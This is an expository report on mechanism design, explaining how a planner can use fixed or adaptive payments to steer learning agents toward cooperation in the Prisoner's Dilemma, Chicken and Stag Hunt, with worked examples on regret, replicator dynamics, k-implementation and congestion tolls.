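# Steering self-interested agents toward cooperation: interventions that adapt over time compared with incentives fixed in advance

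## Social dilemmas, learning agents and a planner who can pay

In a social dilemma, everyone in a group does better if all cooperate than if none do, but each member has some reason not to cooperate. Fishing crews that share a stock face one, as do firms that would all gain from a new technology if enough of them adopted it. People often resolve these dilemmas themselves by returning favours or guarding their reputations. When that fails, an outside party can change the payoffs, as a government does when it subsidises early adopters. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) gives the example of police and courts punishing violence.

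This report calls the outside party the planner; the literature also uses mediator, principal and interested party. The planner can set rewards and penalties once and leave them in place, or change them as the agents learn. The first is the usual approach in mechanism design, the part of economics that studies how to write rules under which self-interested agents produce a desired result. The choice depends largely on what agents do while they are still adjusting, which is easier to see in a few games small enough to work out by hand.

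### Three games

In each game, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player receives R (reward) if both cooperate, P (punishment) if both defect, T (temptation) for defecting on a cooperator, and S (sucker) for cooperating with a defector. The numbers below come from Baumann and colleagues, who fix R at 3 and P at 1 and vary T and S.

| Game | R | P | T | S | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
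|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects in separate cells can each stay silent or betray the other. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone.

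A game is a social dilemma only if mutual cooperation gives a higher payoff than both mutual defection (R > P) and being exploited (R > S). It must also give more than taking turns exploiting each other, so R must exceed the average of T and S. Chicken narrowly meets this condition, with R at 3 and the average at 2.75. Players must also have a reason to defect, which can be greed, fear or both. Greed is the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and fear is the loss a player avoids by not cooperating with a defector. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* defines both purely as differences between payoffs. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, Chicken has only greed and the Stag Hunt has only fear.

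Write $g$ for greed and $f$ for fear, and suppose a player expects the other to cooperate with probability $x$. Defecting then earns more than cooperating by

$$x\,g + (1-x)\,f .$$

In the Prisoner's Dilemma this equals 1 for every $x$. In Chicken it equals $1.5x - 1$, and in the Stag Hunt it equals $1 - 2x$.

A strategy is dominant if it does at least as well as any alternative whatever the other players do. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) also requires it to do strictly better than each alternative in at least one case. Defection is dominant in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since it earns 4 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. Chicken and the Stag Hunt have no dominant strategy, because the advantage of defecting changes sign at $x = 2/3$ in Chicken and at $x = 1/2$ in the Stag Hunt. A player's best choice in these two games therefore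 depends on what it expects the other player to do.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. If both players cooperate, one who switches to defection gains $g$, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 0.5 in Chicken and −1 in the Stag Hunt. Mutual cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium only in the Stag Hunt. If both players defect, one who switches to cooperation gains $-f$, which makes mutual defection an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt but not in Chicken. Chicken has two equilibria in which one player cooperates and the other defects, for a combined payoff of 5.5 instead of the 6 from mutual cooperation, and a third in which each player cooperates with probability two thirds.

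So the planner's job differs between the games. In the Stag Hunt, the planner has to move the players from one equilibrium to another, where their own interests then keep them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, cooperation lasts only while something offsets greed, and the size of greed also determines the cost of implementing cooperation with a fixed scheme.

Players seldom have identical payoffs, so *Fairness over Equality* (2026) states the greed and fear conditions with separate payoffs for each player. A deeper problem is that matrix games treat cooperation as a single move. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) argues that in real dilemmas the choice to cooperate extends over time, so cooperativeness is a property of a whole policy, a way of acting across many situations. A planner who watches a fishing fleet for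 a day may not be able to tell which boats are cooperating.

### Agents that are still learning

Showing that a pair of strategies is an equilibrium does not show that agents will reach it. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, treats these as separate questions and regards Nash equilibrium as a sound consistency condition but a poor target for a learning algorithm. Describing the path agents take requires a model of how they learn. Research in this field mostly uses two such models.

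The first model puts a limit on how badly an agent can do in hindsight. From here on, $T$ counts rounds, and the temptation payoff appears only through greed. Let $u_i$ be agent $i$'s payoff from the game and $p_i^{(t)}$ the planner's payment rule in round $t$, and let $a^{(t)}$ be the actions the agents take in that round. The agent's total payoff for choosing $a$, with everyone else's moves as they were, is

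$$v_i^{(t)}(a) = u_i\big(a, a_{-i}^{(t)}\big) + p_i^{(t)}\big(a, a_{-i}^{(t)}\big),$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of the others. Its regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(T) = \max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_i^{(t)}(a) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_i^{(t)}\big(a_i^{(t)}\big).$$

The regret $\mathrm{Reg}_i(T)$ is what the best single action would have earned minus what the agent earned. An agent is a no-regret learner if $\mathrm{Reg}_i(T)/T$ goes to zero or below. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) uses the same quantity, with mixed strategies and divided by a constant that keeps its scale fixed.

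Suppose that over ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with no planner, one player always cooperates while the other cooperates six times and defects four times. The first player earns 18. Defecting throughout against the same ten moves would have earned 28, so its regret is 10. Defection earns exactly 1 more than cooperation in every round of this game, so regret equals the number of rounds in which the player cooperated, and a no-regret learner has to cooperate in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero. With a bonus of 1.1 for cooperating, cooperation earns 0.1 more than defection, so each defection adds 0.1 to regret. The comparison holds the other player's moves fixed, so regret does not include the effect of any retaliation that defecting would have provoked.

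The no-regret assumption is appealing because it covers many learning methods at once. In one standard method, multiplicative weights, an action's probability grows exponentially with its total past payoff, and the learner's regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than roughly $\sqrt{T}$. But the assumption may be unrealistic for people. In *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024) object that keeping regret low usually requires carefully processing the whole history of play, whereas people rely heavily on recent experience. They study agents whose next policy depends only on their current policy and current rewards.

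Replicator dynamics, the second model, has that property. It comes from evolutionary biology and describes a population in which strategies that earn more than average spread. If $x_k$ is the share of the population using strategy $k$, $\pi_k$ what that strategy earns and $\bar\pi$ the population average, then

$$\dot{x}_k = x_k\,(\pi_k - \bar\pi).$$

With only two strategies, and $x$ now the share of cooperators, this becomes

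$$\dot{x} = -x(1-x)\,\big[x\,g + (1-x)\,f\big].$$

In the Stag Hunt with 60% cooperators, a cooperator earns 1.8 on average, a defector 1.6 and the population 1.72, so the share of cooperators grows at a rate of 0.6 × (1.8 − 1.72) = 0.048. With 40% cooperators, the share shrinks at the same rate, and the tipping point is one half. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation shrinks from any mixed starting population, and in Chicken the population settles at two thirds cooperators.

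The equation can describe learning as well as biological evolution. Garrido-Merchán sets out a known theorem that a simple trial-and-error rule for individual players follows the same equation when its steps are very small. Huang and colleagues use the equation to describe agents that learn by natural policy gradient, a common method in machine learning. The tipping point depends on the payoffs. In the Stag Hunt that Huang and colleagues draw on, the payoff is 5 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 4 for defecting on a cooperator, and cooperation grows unaided only when its share is above two thirds.

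Baumann and colleagues ran the three games with two simple learners, each starting with a 25% probability of cooperating. After 4,000 episodes with no planner, the probability of mutual cooperation was 0.004% in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, and 3.7% in Chicken. The Stag Hunt result fits the equation, since 25% is below one half. In Chicken the combined payoff was 5.44, close to the 5.5 produced when one player gives way and the other takes advantage. Two separate learners can split into these roles, which a single mixed population cannot do.

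Learners in these games do settle, but slowly and possibly on the wrong outcome. In other games they may never settle. In rock-paper-scissors, replicator dynamics circles the equilibrium forever, and multiplicative weights drifts away from it. In a run by Garrido-Merchán with a step size of 0.1, one player's probability of choosing rock went from 0.4 to 0.138 over two thousand steps, although its equilibrium value is one third. The average of play over time still converges to the equilibrium, and this is the sense in which no-regret learning works. In general games, the average is only guaranteed to approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which are patterns of joint play in which no agent would gain by committing beforehand to one fixed action.

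A better learning rule may not solve the problem. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, proved that in some games every deterministic rule without memory has starting points that do not lead to a Nash equilibrium. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that this proof relies heavily on a demanding definition of convergence and on a degenerate game, one with numerical coincidences that almost all games lack. They describe rules that do reach equilibrium in non-degenerate games. However, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient method can compute even one step of those rules, and nobody has found a rule with efficiently computable steps that reaches Nash equilibrium in every game.

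Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) observe in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* that agents that adapt with limited information need not come near any fixed equilibrium within the period that matters. A planner who designs for the equilibrium of the altered game may therefore run out of money before the agents reach it.

### What the planner can do

Papers differ in how much power they give the planner. Monderer and Tennenholtz give it very little. It cannot redesign the game, forbid a strategy or fine anyone, and can only promise payments of zero or more. For the promises to work, the planner must see which actions the players take, and the players must believe that it will pay. Baumann and colleagues let their planner impose penalties as well as give rewards. In both cases, the planner offers a payment for every possible outcome but makes only the payment for the outcome that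 occurs, so large offers can cost little if the outcomes that trigger them are rare.

Interventions fall into four kinds, according to what the payment in a given round may depend on.

| Kind | What the payment depends on | Example in the Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scheme | The actions in that round | 1 to each cooperator, in every round |
| Timetable set in advance | Those actions and the round number | 1 to each cooperator for 50 rounds, then nothing |
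| Rule that responds to current behaviour | Those actions and how agents behave at present | 1 to each cooperator while fewer than 55% cooperate |
| Rule that learns from history | Those actions and the record of past behaviour and payments | A bonus whose size depends on how strongly agents reacted to earlier bonuses |

A timetable and a responsive rule can work much alike, but their results can differ when the planner has misjudged its agents. In the Stag Hunt under replicator dynamics, starting with 25% cooperators, a bonus of 1 for each cooperator changes the equation to $\dot{x} = 2x^2(1-x)$, and the share of cooperators reaches one half after about 1.55 units of time. A timetable that stops the bonus after 2 units succeeds. If the agents learn at half the speed the planner assumed, they need about 3.1 units, so the same timetable stops too soon and cooperation collapses. The rule that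 pays until 55% cooperate succeeds at either learning speed, provided the planner can measure the share.

Current behaviour can still give the planner too little information to set payments well. Two populations may both have 40% cooperators today, even though one responds quickly to money and the other slowly, and the planner can distinguish them only by how they reacted to earlier payments. Huang and colleagues therefore let payments depend on the whole history. Their planner has a list of learning rules that the agents might be using and must steer them in a single run, without resetting them. In other work, the planner does not know what the agents want. Yorulmaz and Başar have it infer unknown payoffs from the outcomes it sees while it steers, and *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) describes a planner that estimates preferences from noisy responses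 and adjusts its incentives as the estimates improve.

### The planner's problem

Steering means moving agents that are still learning from their present behaviour to a target behaviour. The steering gap is how far from the target they end up, and the steering cost is the total the planner spent getting them there. The planner wants both to be small, so its problem is to choose payment rules for rounds 1 to $T$ that minimise a weighted sum:

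$$\min_{p^{(1)},\dots,\,p^{(T)}} \;\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\mathrm{Gap}\big(x^{(T+1)}\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{Cost}^{(t)}\Big].$$

Here $x^{(T+1)}$ is the agents' behaviour after the last payment, $\mathrm{Cost}^{(t)}$ is what the planner expects to pay out in round $t$, and $\lambda$ is the weight on that cost. Huang and colleagues solve essentially this problem, averaged over the learning rules on their list.

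Papers differ in how they measure the two quantities. Agents who defect for 99 rounds and cooperate from the hundredth onwards leave almost no gap by the measure above. Zhang and colleagues compare the target with play averaged over all rounds, and would count those 99 rounds as a failure. They also require the average payment per round to go to zero, which allows the total to grow without limit as long as it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Similarly, *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025), which studies very large populations, bounds the gap and the cost by quantities that grow with the number of rounds and with the agents' regret. The right measure depends on whether the planner cares about the final state or about everything that happens along the way.

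A fixed scheme is a candidate solution to this problem in which $p^{(1)} = p^{(2)} = \dots = p^{(T)}$. A planner free to vary its rule can therefore never do worse than one restricted to fixed schemes, as long as extra observation and rule changes cost nothing and agents respond to each offer without trying to influence the next. Most of the disagreement over which approach is better is about these conditions.

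### A varying payment under a fixed rule

It can be hard to tell a fixed incentive from a dynamic one. Suppose that in the Stag Hunt the planner promises 1.5 to any player who cooperates while the other defects, and nothing otherwise. It pays nothing while both defect, 1.5 when one tries cooperating, and nothing again once both cooperate. The payments change from round to round with the players' actions, so the planner appears to be responding to behaviour.

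The promise is nevertheless a fixed scheme, because the payoff table it creates is the same in every round. It raises the payoff for cooperating with a defector from 0 to 1.5, which lowers fear from 1 to −0.5 and makes cooperation dominant. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same promise would remove fear but leave greed at 1, turning the game into a version of Chicken. Zhang and colleagues build their steering method on a payment of this type, which they take from Monderer and Tennenholtz. The intervention would be dynamic if the planner instead raised the promise by 0.1 after every defection it saw, because the same pair of actions would then earn different amounts in different rounds.

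The planner could also set this second rule in advance, by writing down "add 0.1 after every defection" on the first day and never changing it. The same holds for much more elaborate interventions. Huang and colleagues compute their whole strategy before the first round and do not revise it, yet the payments it prescribes depend on everything the agents have done. So the test of a fixed incentive is whether identical actions always earn identical payments, not just whether the rule was set once. When they do, agents play the same altered game repeatedly, and nothing they do today changes tomorrow's offer. Under a timetable, the offer changes but the agents cannot influence it. Once payments depend on past behaviour, an agent that understands the rule may find it worthwhile to defect now for a larger bonus later.

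## Incentives fixed in advance and what they cost

Game theorists usually take the rules as given and work out how people will play. In mechanism design, as Garrido-Merchán summarises it, the designer specifies the behaviour and looks for a game that produces it.

Auctions are the standard example. A seller wants an item to go to the buyer who values it most, but only the buyers know their values. If the winner pays its own bid, every buyer has a reason to bid low. If the winner pays the second-highest bid instead, bidding its true value is a dominant strategy for each buyer, because a buyer's bid affects whether that buyer wins but not what it pays if it wins. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends this idea to many goods by charging each buyer the loss that its presence causes the others.

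A planner who faces an existing social dilemma rarely has that much control. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's example, a network manager cannot simply replace the communication protocols everyone already uses. Their theory of k-implementation covers a planner whose only power is that people believe its promises.

### Promises that the planner never has to keep

The planner can only promise non-negative payments for actions it can observe. The theory assumes only that agents avoid dominated strategies. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, they need not predict correctly what others will do. The number $k$ is the most the planner will have to pay if the agents behave this way.

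Suppose two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent gets 6 if it is alone on the fast provider and 4 if it is alone on the slow one. If both choose the same provider, each gets half that payoff.

| | Agent 2: fast | Agent 2: slow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: fast | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Agent 1: slow | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

The planner wants the agents to split up. It promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose fast, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose slow. Agent 1 now gets 13 instead of 3 when both choose fast, so fast is its dominant strategy. Agent 2 gets 12 instead of 2 when both choose slow, so slow is its dominant strategy. Agent 1 therefore chooses fast and agent 2 chooses slow, and the planner pays nothing because neither condition for payment is met.

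Agent 2 may resent always getting the slow provider. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that a planner with a suitable randomising device can also implement any correlated equilibrium for free. In a correlated equilibrium, each agent does best to follow a private recommendation as long as the others follow theirs. Tossing a coin to decide which agent gets the fast provider would give each agent 5 on average.

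### The price of an outcome

Let $z$ be the outcome the planner wants, $z_i$ agent $i$'s part in it and $z_{-i}$ everyone else's. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the price of $z$ is

$$k(z)=\sum_i \max_{a}\big[u_i(a,z_{-i})-u_i(z_i,z_{-i})\big].$$

In words, the planner adds up the most that each agent could gain by deviating while everyone else complies.

In the proof, the planner offers nothing for alternatives to $z_i$, because paying for them would only make $z_i$ less attractive. For $z_i$ to be dominant, it must be at least as good as every alternative when the others play $z_{-i}$, so the payment promised for that case must cover the agent's largest gain from deviating. No scheme can therefore cost less than the sum of these gains across agents. The planner also needs to pay no more than this sum, because every other promise applies only when another agent departs from $z$. It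 can make those promises as large as it likes, since no such outcome occurs once every agent has a dominant strategy.

An agent's best gain from deviating is never negative, because the agent can always stay with $z_i$. The price is therefore zero if $z$ is a Nash equilibrium and positive otherwise.

In the three games of the previous section, the gain from deviating from mutual cooperation is greed, or zero if greed is negative. These promises achieve the lowest price in each game:

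| Game | Promise to a cooperator if the other cooperates | Promise to a cooperator if the other defects | Price per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Chicken | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

Offsetting fear costs nothing if both players cooperate, because the promised payment goes only to a player who cooperates while the other defects. Offsetting greed requires payments in every round, so a thousand rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma cost 2,000.

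Whether that is good value depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner spends 2 to raise the players' combined payoff from 2 to 6. In Chicken, where one player usually gives way and the other takes advantage, it spends 1 to raise the combined payoff from 5.5 to 6. The players keep the money, so none of it is wasted from their point of view. But a planner who weighs its own spending equally against the players' gains from the game itself should not intervene in Chicken, because it would spend 1 to add only 0.5.

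The formula gives the cost of one outcome at a time. The problem is much harder for a planner who would accept any of several outcomes. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that finding the cheapest way to keep agents within a given set of outcomes is NP-hard even with two agents, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case.

### Fines that nobody pays

The price of 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma applies only when the planner cannot punish defectors. If it can fine each defector 1.1, defecting on a cooperator earns 2.9, less than the 3 from cooperating, and defecting on a defector earns −0.1, less than the 0 from cooperating. Cooperation is then dominant, so nobody defects or pays a fine, and the price falls to zero.

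A bonus of 1.1 for cooperating would have the same effect on behaviour as the fine, and agents would learn to cooperate just as fast. Both incentives change the difference in payoff between the two actions by the same amount, and regret and the replicator equation depend only on that difference. But the bonus would cost the planner 2.2 per round for as long as it wanted cooperation, while the fine would raise some money at first and then none. If the planner taxed both players 1.1 to pay for the bonus, the scheme would be equivalent to the fine.

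The calculation leaves out some drawbacks of fines. The planner still has to watch for defection, and players make mistakes. A player who defects by accident in 5% of rounds loses an average of 0.055 per round to the fine. Players may also quit if they can, because someone who expects the other player to defect could earn 1 before the fine but at most 0 after it. Mechanism designers call a scheme individually rational if agents do at least as well by taking part as by staying out. The fine may meet this condition only once everyone cooperates.

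### A toll that follows the traffic

In the tradition that began with the economist Arthur Pigou, the right charge for an action equals the harm it does to others. That harm often depends on what everyone else is doing. William Sandholm (2002), in *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing*, applies this idea to a planner who manages a road network without knowing how much each driver values the trip. The planner can count the cars on each road but cannot track individual drivers.

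If a share $q$ of the population uses a road and each driver suffers a delay $c(q)$, one more driver adds $c'(q)$ to the delay of all the others. The planner charges each driver

$$\tau(q) = q\,c'(q),$$

using the traffic on the road at that moment. Singapore has charged drivers to enter its centre since 1975, at first by checking window stickers. As Sandholm notes, the electronic system that replaced the stickers in 1998 makes it possible to vary charges with current congestion.

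Suppose a road's delay is $q$ when a share $q$ of potential drivers use it, and their values for the trip are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With no toll, half of them drive. A toll equal to the delay reduces this to the efficient share, one third, because the delay and toll add up to $2q$ and the driver who is just willing to make the trip values it at $1-q$. If values are instead spread evenly between 0 and 2, the efficient share is one half, and the same rule produces it. A constant toll of one third, which was right for the first population, would lead five ninths of the second to drive.

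The rule works because it aligns each driver's interest with the total. Let $W$ be the population's total payoff before tolls, $x_k$ the share choosing action $k$, and $\hat\pi_k$ what that action earns after tolls. Under this rule $\hat\pi_k = \partial W/\partial x_k$, so

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = \sum_k \hat\pi_k\,\dot{x}_k .$$

The sum is positive whenever actions with higher payoffs tend to spread faster, and the total then keeps rising until nobody gains by switching. Sandholm therefore does not need to know exactly how drivers learn. If $W$ is concave, it has no lower peak where the population could get stuck, so the drivers reach the efficient state from any starting point. *Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation* (Sandholm, 2004) extends the result to computer networks, pollution, and drivers who also choose when to leave home.

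The same rule can set the fines in a social dilemma where a large population plays one of the three games in random pairs. Each defector pays for the harm it does its partner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that harm is always 3. In the Stag Hunt it is 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 if the partner defects, so the average fine rises with the share of cooperators. With these fines, cooperation earns more than defection in every mixed population in all three games, so it spreads until everyone cooperates and nobody is fined.

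This success depends on the payoffs. If a hare hunter in the Stag Hunt instead gets 1 whatever the other player does, defecting lowers a cooperating partner's payoff by 3 and doesn't affect a defecting partner's. The fine then lowers the tipping point from one third cooperators to one sixth, so a population with 10% cooperators still ends up all defecting. When so few people hunt stag, an extra stag hunter usually gets nothing and helps nobody, so a little more cooperation lowers the total payoff.

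Sandholm (2005), in *Pigouvian Pricing and Stochastic Evolutionary Implementation*, deals with such cases by letting agents make occasional mistakes, which are rarer when they would lose the agent more payoff. Under the pricing rule, if mistakes are rare enough, the population spends nearly all its time at the efficient state in the long run, wherever it began. Reaching that state may take a very long time, because many agents have to err at about the same time to move the population past the tipping point.

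A constant charge can be safer than one that tracks behaviour. *Beyond Pigouvian Taxes* (Babaioff, Mundel and Nisan, 2021) studies a shared resource whose planner knows the harm from each level of use but not the demand. If each extra user does more harm than the last, a tax that tracks use leads to the optimum. Otherwise it can lead to an equilibrium whose social cost is any number of times the optimum, and no other tax rule avoids this in general. But if the harm from an extra user varies by at most a factor of $H$ across levels of use, a constant tax set at the geometric mean of the highest and lowest values of that harm keeps the social cost of the worst equilibrium within $\sqrt{H}$ times the optimum (10 times when $H$ is 100). Under the tracking tax, the worst case grows in proportion to $H$.

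More precise tracking does not always help either. When drivers value their time differently, the harm a car causes depends on who else is on the road, but the planner may see only how many cars there are. In *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* (Fujishima, 2025), the planner sets tolls as if each road carried the mix of drivers it would have at the optimum. On a simple network with two groups of drivers, this rule can lead to the optimum from any mixed starting point in cases where tolls based on the exact current harm do not.

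### Is the toll fixed or dynamic?

These tolls are a fixed scheme by the test in the previous section, although Sandholm calls them variable and drivers do see them change. The same behaviour by everyone always leads to the same payments. In the example, the toll is one third whenever a third of the population uses the road.

The same reasoning applies to the bonus that stops once 55% of a population cooperates. The previous section listed it as a rule that responds to current behaviour, but it can reasonably be called either responsive or fixed in advance. With two learners, a payment tied to their probabilities of cooperating differs from one tied to the moves they happen to make. In a large population, this distinction disappears because the share who cooperate is a summary of everyone's moves.

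Incentives are adaptive when payments depend on the past. If the planner bases today's toll on last month's traffic, the same journey can cost different amounts at different times. Sandholm's planner also adapts the incentive if it lets traffic settle under the variable toll and then fixes the toll at the efficient level. The fixed toll brings drivers back to the efficient state after a disturbance, as long as demand has not changed. It has to stay in place because drivers would otherwise ignore the delay they cause others.

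### Private information that arrives over time

Dynamic mechanism design mostly studies rules that the planner commits to at the start, while the agents' private information changes over time. For example, two laboratories that share a machine might learn each week how urgently they need it. The planner wants the machine to go where it does the most good, which requires honest reports every week.

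*The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) bases each agent's payment on its marginal contribution, much as the VCG mechanism does for a single decision. If one laboratory's use of the machine this week would make the other miss a deadline next month, the first pays for that loss as well. Every agent then finds it worthwhile to report honestly and keep participating after every possible history. *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Athey and Segal, 2013) also balances the budget, so the agents' payments add up to zero. The survey *Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2019) also covers mechanisms that maximise the seller's revenue, including auctions whose bidders' values change over time.

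Payments in these mechanisms can depend on past reports, so the incentives are not strictly fixed. But the planner does not respond to how agents learn. The theory assumes that agents understand the whole contract and play its equilibrium from the start.

### What a fixed scheme takes for granted

A planner who sets incentives once relies on knowing the agents' payoffs, on being believed, and on the agents reaching the behaviour the theory predicts.

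A modest error about payoffs can undo most of the effect. If the planner promises the payments in the table for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but greed is actually 1.3 instead of 1, cooperation is no longer dominant. Under replicator dynamics, the population settles at 25% cooperators, and the planner keeps paying about 0.27 per person every round.

Sometimes no payment works. In an example by Monderer and Tennenholtz, an agent knows privately which of two games it is playing, and the planner wants a different action in each. The planner sees only the action, so it must promise the same payments in both games. The payment for one action would have to be at least 7 higher than the payment for the other in the first game and at least 1 lower in the second, which is impossible. Some private information is less of a problem. In VCG auctions that never hand out unnecessary goods, the planner can still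 implement, at no cost, any equilibrium that holds whatever the bidders' values turn out to be.

Running a scheme for a long time need not reveal the mistake. Feng and Liu (2026), in *Stable Mechanisms*, study a planner who learns about agents only from what they do under its own rules. A shop with a posted price learns how many customers will pay that price, but not how much more they would have paid. Suppose 60 customers value a product at about 2 and 40 at about 6. A price of 2 brings in about 200 and a price of 6 about 240, but a shop that charges 2 will lose revenue if it raises the price slightly. Feng and Liu show that prices at such local peaks can persist even with a little outside information, but suboptimal prices do not survive if revenue has only one peak. A planner who pays a bonus of 1.5 for cooperation is in a similar position, since it cannot learn from universal cooperation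 that 1.1 would have been enough.

Doubts about whether the planner will pay matter most when the scheme ends up costing it nothing, because the agents never see it pay. In the Stag Hunt, cooperation is dominant only if players believe the chance of receiving the promised 1.5 is above two thirds. Agents need less confidence in a larger promise. With 10 on offer in the two-provider game, agent 1 only needs to believe the chance of payment is above 10%, and agent 2 that it is above 40%. But the planner also has more reason to break a larger promise if it ever falls due.

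Even when every agent has a dominant strategy, where the third premise looks safest, an agent paid exactly the lowest price is indifferent between cooperating and defecting if its partner cooperates. The incentive therefore weakens as cooperation spreads. Under replicator dynamics, with the promises in the table for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the share of cooperators takes about 1,040 units of time to rise from 25% to 99%. Paying 1.1 to every cooperator cuts that to about 57 units and raises the cost of full cooperation from 2 to 2.2 per round. Each defection then forgoes at least 0.1, so any no-regret learner with a regret of 100 after 10,000 rounds has defected at most 1,000 times.

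That guarantee requires a single action that beats all the others. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) proves that in some larger games, certain no-regret algorithms can settle quickly while every agent plays a strictly dominated strategy in every round. An agent can do this by switching among several bad actions, each worse than a different alternative, so that no single fixed action would have done better overall. The result relies on algorithms chosen to produce it, but it weakens the case for schemes that aim only to rule out dominated strategies. Agents avoid the problem if they have no swap regret, meaning that they could not have done better by replacing every use of one action with another. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that their play forms a correlated equilibrium, which never includes a strictly dominated action.

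Another response is to design the rules so that agents can learn the equilibrium. Garjani, Shokri and Kebriaei (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Mechanism Design with Stochastic Dynamic Stability*, do this for limited resources such as electricity at charging stations. Each agent requests an amount and proposes a price. Its payment depends partly on the prices that others propose, with a penalty for proposing a price far from theirs. The payment rule is fixed and has a single, efficient equilibrium, where payments between agents cancel out, so the planner spends nothing. The planner also supplies a learning algorithm that provably converges to that equilibrium, even though agents see only noisy samples of their own satisfaction. In a simulation with 50 electric-vehicle users on the Sioux Falls road network, charging demand and proposed prices settled.

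The guarantee holds only if the value of extra resources diminishes fast enough, one round of the agents' responses never pushes two different starting points further apart, and the agents run the algorithm they receive. An earlier design, in *Distributed Mechanism Design with Learning Guarantees* (Sinha and Anastasopoulos, 2017), is less strict about which algorithm agents use. Its payment rules make responses draw closer together each round, so agents converge under a class of learning rules, whether they react to the latest round or to the average of all past play.

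Two other works study agents that repeatedly adjust their actions in whatever direction raises their own payoff. *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives conditions under which incentives lead such agents to an efficient equilibrium from any starting point. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games* (2026) proves convergence for a class of games that includes ordinary first-price auctions, whose rules were not designed with learning in mind. The proof requires all players to start with the same strategy and update it in the same way.

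Even when agents reach the target, the price formula omits what the planner pays while they are learning. In a Stag Hunt that starts with 25% cooperators, suppose the planner promises 1.5 to anyone who cooperates with a defector. Under replicator dynamics, the planner pays about 1.41 per member of the population before cooperation is complete, although the formula gives a price of zero. The payments then stop, so the average per round shrinks towards zero. Zhang and colleagues' method for steering no-regret learners is also designed to achieve this.

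## Steering learning agents with payments that vanish on average

The planner in the last section's Stag Hunt could eventually stop paying because replicator dynamics determines how fast a population responds to a better payoff. Zhang and colleagues study a planner who knows nothing about how its agents learn except a limit on their regret. They prove that this planner can still steer the agents to an equilibrium of the game with an average payment per round that shrinks towards zero, although its total spending has no upper limit.

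### What counts as success

Payoffs in this section lie between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise. The planner knows the game and a function $R(T)$ that limits every agent's regret over $T$ rounds and grows more slowly than $T$. In each round it can offer each agent between 0 and some cap $M$ for each outcome. An agent can then earn up to $M+1$ in a round, so the limit on its regret grows in the same proportion:

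$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(T) \le (M+1)\,R(T).$$

For two actions, $R(T)=\sqrt{T}$ is about the right size. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* gives a standard bound for multiplicative weights, whose expected regret on this scale is at most about $1.67\sqrt{T}$.

The planner has to meet two requirements as $T$ grows. The average payment that each agent actually receives must go to zero, and play must become indistinguishable from the target equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues measure the second with the directness gap. If $s_T(z)$ is the share of rounds that end in outcome $z$, and $d(z)$ is the share that would do so under the target, the gap is

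$$\sum_z \big|\,s_T(z)-d(z)\,\big| .$$

When the target is a single outcome, the gap is twice the share of rounds that end in any other outcome. If agents reach the target in nine rounds out of ten, the gap is 0.2, because the target's share is 0.1 too low and the other outcomes' combined share is 0.1 too high.

### Why no fixed budget is enough

Suppose two firms each choose between an old and a new technical standard. Each earns 1 if both choose the new one, 0.5 if both choose the old one and nothing if they differ. Matching on either standard is an equilibrium, and the planner wants the new one. For any total budget $B$, Zhang and colleagues construct learners whose regret, measured on the same scale as $R(T)$, never exceeds $2\sqrt{T}$, but who choose the old standard in all but $B^2+2B$ rounds.

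In each of the first $B^2$ rounds, the firms play any Nash equilibrium of the game with that round's offers added. Neither firm could have gained by switching, so their regret over these rounds is at most zero. After that, both choose the old standard whenever doing so is an equilibrium given the planner's offers.

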